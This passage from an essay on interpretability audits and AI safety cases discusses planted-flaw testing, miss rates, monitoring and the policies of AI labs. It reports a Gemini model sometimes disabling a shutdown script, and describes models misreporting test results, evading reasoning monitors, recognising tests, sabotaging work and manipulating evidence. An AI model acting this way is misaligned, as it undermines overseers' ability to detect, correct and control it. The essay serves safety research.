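4. They have tested inputs unlike the tool's training data.
5. Nobody has trained the model to pass the audit.

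"The model misreports the results of software tests" describes a flaw specific enough to plant, recognise and test for, unlike "the model is misaligned". Naming the behaviour also determines which planted flaws count as similar to it. To measure sensitivity, one group should plant the flaws and another should look for them, in models as close as possible to the one in question. The second group should also examine some harmless models, because an auditor could achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging every model.

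To test whether the reconstruction error contains part of a harmful mechanism, researchers could take a model with a planted flaw and replace its activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. If the harmful behaviour stops while the model's other abilities remain intact, part of the mechanism was probably in the error, and an auditor who looked only at latents might have missed it. If the behaviour continues, the dictionary captures enough to produce it, but an auditor still has to recognise the relevant latents. An auditor can avoid this problem by using a probe, but only for properties that somebody has named.

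For a claim about software tests, the unfamiliar inputs might include long programming sessions, unusual programming languages, and dates later than anything in the tool's training data. Some should come from people trying to make the audit fail. A claim limited to the tested kinds of input would still be useful if developers restricted the model to inputs of those kinds.

Developers can easily violate the last condition by accident. In Illustration 1, for example, the developer might retrain every model that raises an alarm until it passes. If retraining removes half of the detected flaws and hides the other half, all 1,000 models now pass, but about 31 are still flawed. A model that passes then has a 3.1% probability of being flawed, instead of 1.4%. If retraining only hid flaws, the probability would stay at 5%, and passing the audit would be no evidence against a flaw. Developers can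 reduce this problem by keeping at least one audit method out of training and using it only for the final check.

A claim that met these conditions might be that an audit found no mechanism for misreporting test results in specified kinds of programming sessions. The claim would also include the audit's record on known cases, such as finding 46 of 50 planted mechanisms of this type and wrongly flagging three of 50 harmless models.

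Four misses in 50 gives a miss rate of 8%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. If the probability of a flaw was 5% beforehand, a clean result lowers it to about 0.4%, or to about 1% if the true miss rate is 19%. A clean result would be much better evidence than a high reconstruction score, but it wouldn't be a safety guarantee, because it gives the probability that a mechanism exists and sets no limit on how often the model misreports results.

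### How high should the bar be?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His longer-term aim is a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find many kinds of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power.

Neither goal requires a complete list of features. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet out of perhaps a billion or more, or only about 3%.

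"Most" covers a wide range. With the other figures from Illustration 1, an audit that found 51% of flaws would lower the probability of a flaw from 5% to 2.8%, while one that found 95% would lower it to 0.3%. The essay also suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Finding most jailbreaks would not be enough for that, because attackers could use the rest.

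Amodei would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to 10 years, but worries that AI is advancing too quickly to allow that much time. He compares scanning a model to medical imaging, in which a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it worked. The comparison is helpful, but unlike a drug, training a model to remove whatever a scan finds might hide the problem from later scans. A developer would therefore want the second scan to use a method that had not guided the training.

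Neel Nanda thinks that no current approach, whether it examines a model's internals or only its behaviour, will provide highly reliable protection against AI systems far more capable than people. Some researchers argue that we have to rely on interpretability because a deceptive model could easily fake its behaviour. Nanda calls this an isolated demand for rigour, since it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. He is less sure what might happen if many advanced AI systems worked on the problem.

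He tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though his argument doesn't depend on the number. If a single audit had to provide this reliability, it could miss only one flaw in 1,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 audits with deliberately planted flaws and no misses.

In a July 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin asked Nanda whether deception could be in the 10% or 1% of a model that researchers don't understand. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the cleaner, more understandable part, but he can't be sure. A reader of his argument suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, including any deception in it. Nanda replied that a reconstruction might still contain things researchers had not understood, for example in the exact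 strengths of its latents.

He still thinks interpretability is useful. He told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful, and he recommends combining several imperfect methods. Combining them helps if they miss different flaws. Suppose a developer runs three audits with the error rates from Illustration 1 and releases a model only if all three are clean. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same flaw 1.6% of the time, and three clean results lower the probability of a flaw from 5% to about 0.11%. However, 27% of harmless models raise at least one alarm.

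Independence is a strong assumption. If one flaw in 10 is of a type that none of the three methods can find, and each still misses 25% overall, the probability falls only to about 0.75%. Three dictionaries trained on the same activations would probably miss many of the same flaws. A dictionary, a behavioural test and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would probably have fewer misses in common. Adding a weak method that misses different flaws may therefore help more than improving one the developer already has.

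### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described its shift from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* says that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, although the team doesn't rule it out or want everyone to stop trying.

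The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helped cause the change. It had spent much of 2024 on them, partly on reducing their approximation error, but could not say what a lower error meant unless the error was zero. Nobody knew how low the error needed to be, or how to tell from a given error what the dictionary could do.

The team now recommends "proxy tasks", which are measurable tests that stand in for the real goal. Researchers should choose a task only if success would convince them they had made progress on that goal. For example, the team expected classifiers built from a few latents to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but tests mostly showed that they did not. Better reconstruction scores would not have revealed this. The team still values dictionaries for unexpected discoveries, but not for studying something researchers have already identified.

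Planted-problem audits are proxy tasks too, and according to the post, researchers can improve at a proxy without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a test but miss strategic deception.

The team also recommends trying simple methods first. It investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They answered this narrow question about a specific behaviour by changing the prompt, without listing any features.

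But the result explains behaviour that researchers had already seen, and doesn't show that the model would never resist shutdown for another reason. One commenter on the post objects more broadly that much of the field no longer aims to solve misalignment. Others argue in reply that partial methods can still reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress happens this way. Both positions can be right, because partial methods may be the best use of researchers' time and still be too weak to support the claims developers eventually need to make.

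### What safety cases ask for

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) divides arguments that advanced AI is safe into four types. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted despite being able to cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Interpretability is most relevant to the argument from trust. A developer relying on inability or strong controls may need to know little about a model's features, but the argument from inability stops working as models become more capable.

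In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

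The guidelines rely on training models to behave well, containing them in isolated computer environments and monitoring what they do, none of which requires a complete list of features. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read that reasoning. This applies the condition against training on the audit to written reasoning. The guidelines also say that developers should track whether models recognise tests, with limits beyond which training cannot proceed.

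*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, adds that monitoring should have high recall (sensitivity) for known types of misaligned behaviour. Because this covers only known types, it leaves the same gap as planted flaws that don't resemble the real one. The guidelines partly address this by requiring someone from another team to look for weaknesses in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissenting report. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause all affected training if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case. Evidence that an interpretability tool misses a whole class of flaws could be such a problem, if the case relied on that tool.

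Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI already uses classifiers to monitor activations at every token a model produces. The classifiers pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models.

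In this arrangement, the classifiers don't have to be right every time, because the investigators can dismiss false alarms and containment may limit the harm from what the classifiers miss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as part of its process and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it can't yet fully count on models being aligned. This kind of safety case can tolerate gaps in interpretability as long as the other layers don't fail at the same time.

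Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives interpretability a more explicit role. For AI systems that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research, the company plans to carry out alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and test its auditing methods by trying to defeat them. That test could measure the methods' sensitivity, but the policy doesn't specify a sensitivity level or what share of a model researchers should understand.

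The policy also recommends an industry-wide standard for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to make serious sabotage plausible. Developers should make a "strong argument" that these systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The suggested support for this argument includes limits on what models can access, monitoring, tests showing that they couldn't carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that they have no propensity to deceive or sabotage. The policy doesn't list interpretability, though it could contribute to the evidence about propensities.

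Anthropic now publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months and must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. The reports grew out of a problem with an earlier policy, which required a case against misalignment risks only once a model had passed a certain threshold for automating AI research. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish and dependent on subjective judgements. It therefore wrote a sabotage risk report anyway.

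The argument about sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a structure similar to Illustration 1. It relies on prior expectations and on the findings of the alignment assessment. The prior expectations are based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. If they are too optimistic, the risk remaining after a clean assessment is higher, so reviewers need to examine both the expectations and the findings.

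For the most capable systems, the policy recommends that developers seriously consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. This concern applies to interpretability too, because its results often depend on AI models that describe latents and sort transcripts. Planted-problem audits could also test for such manipulation if the researchers planted flaws in the auditing models as well as the audited ones.
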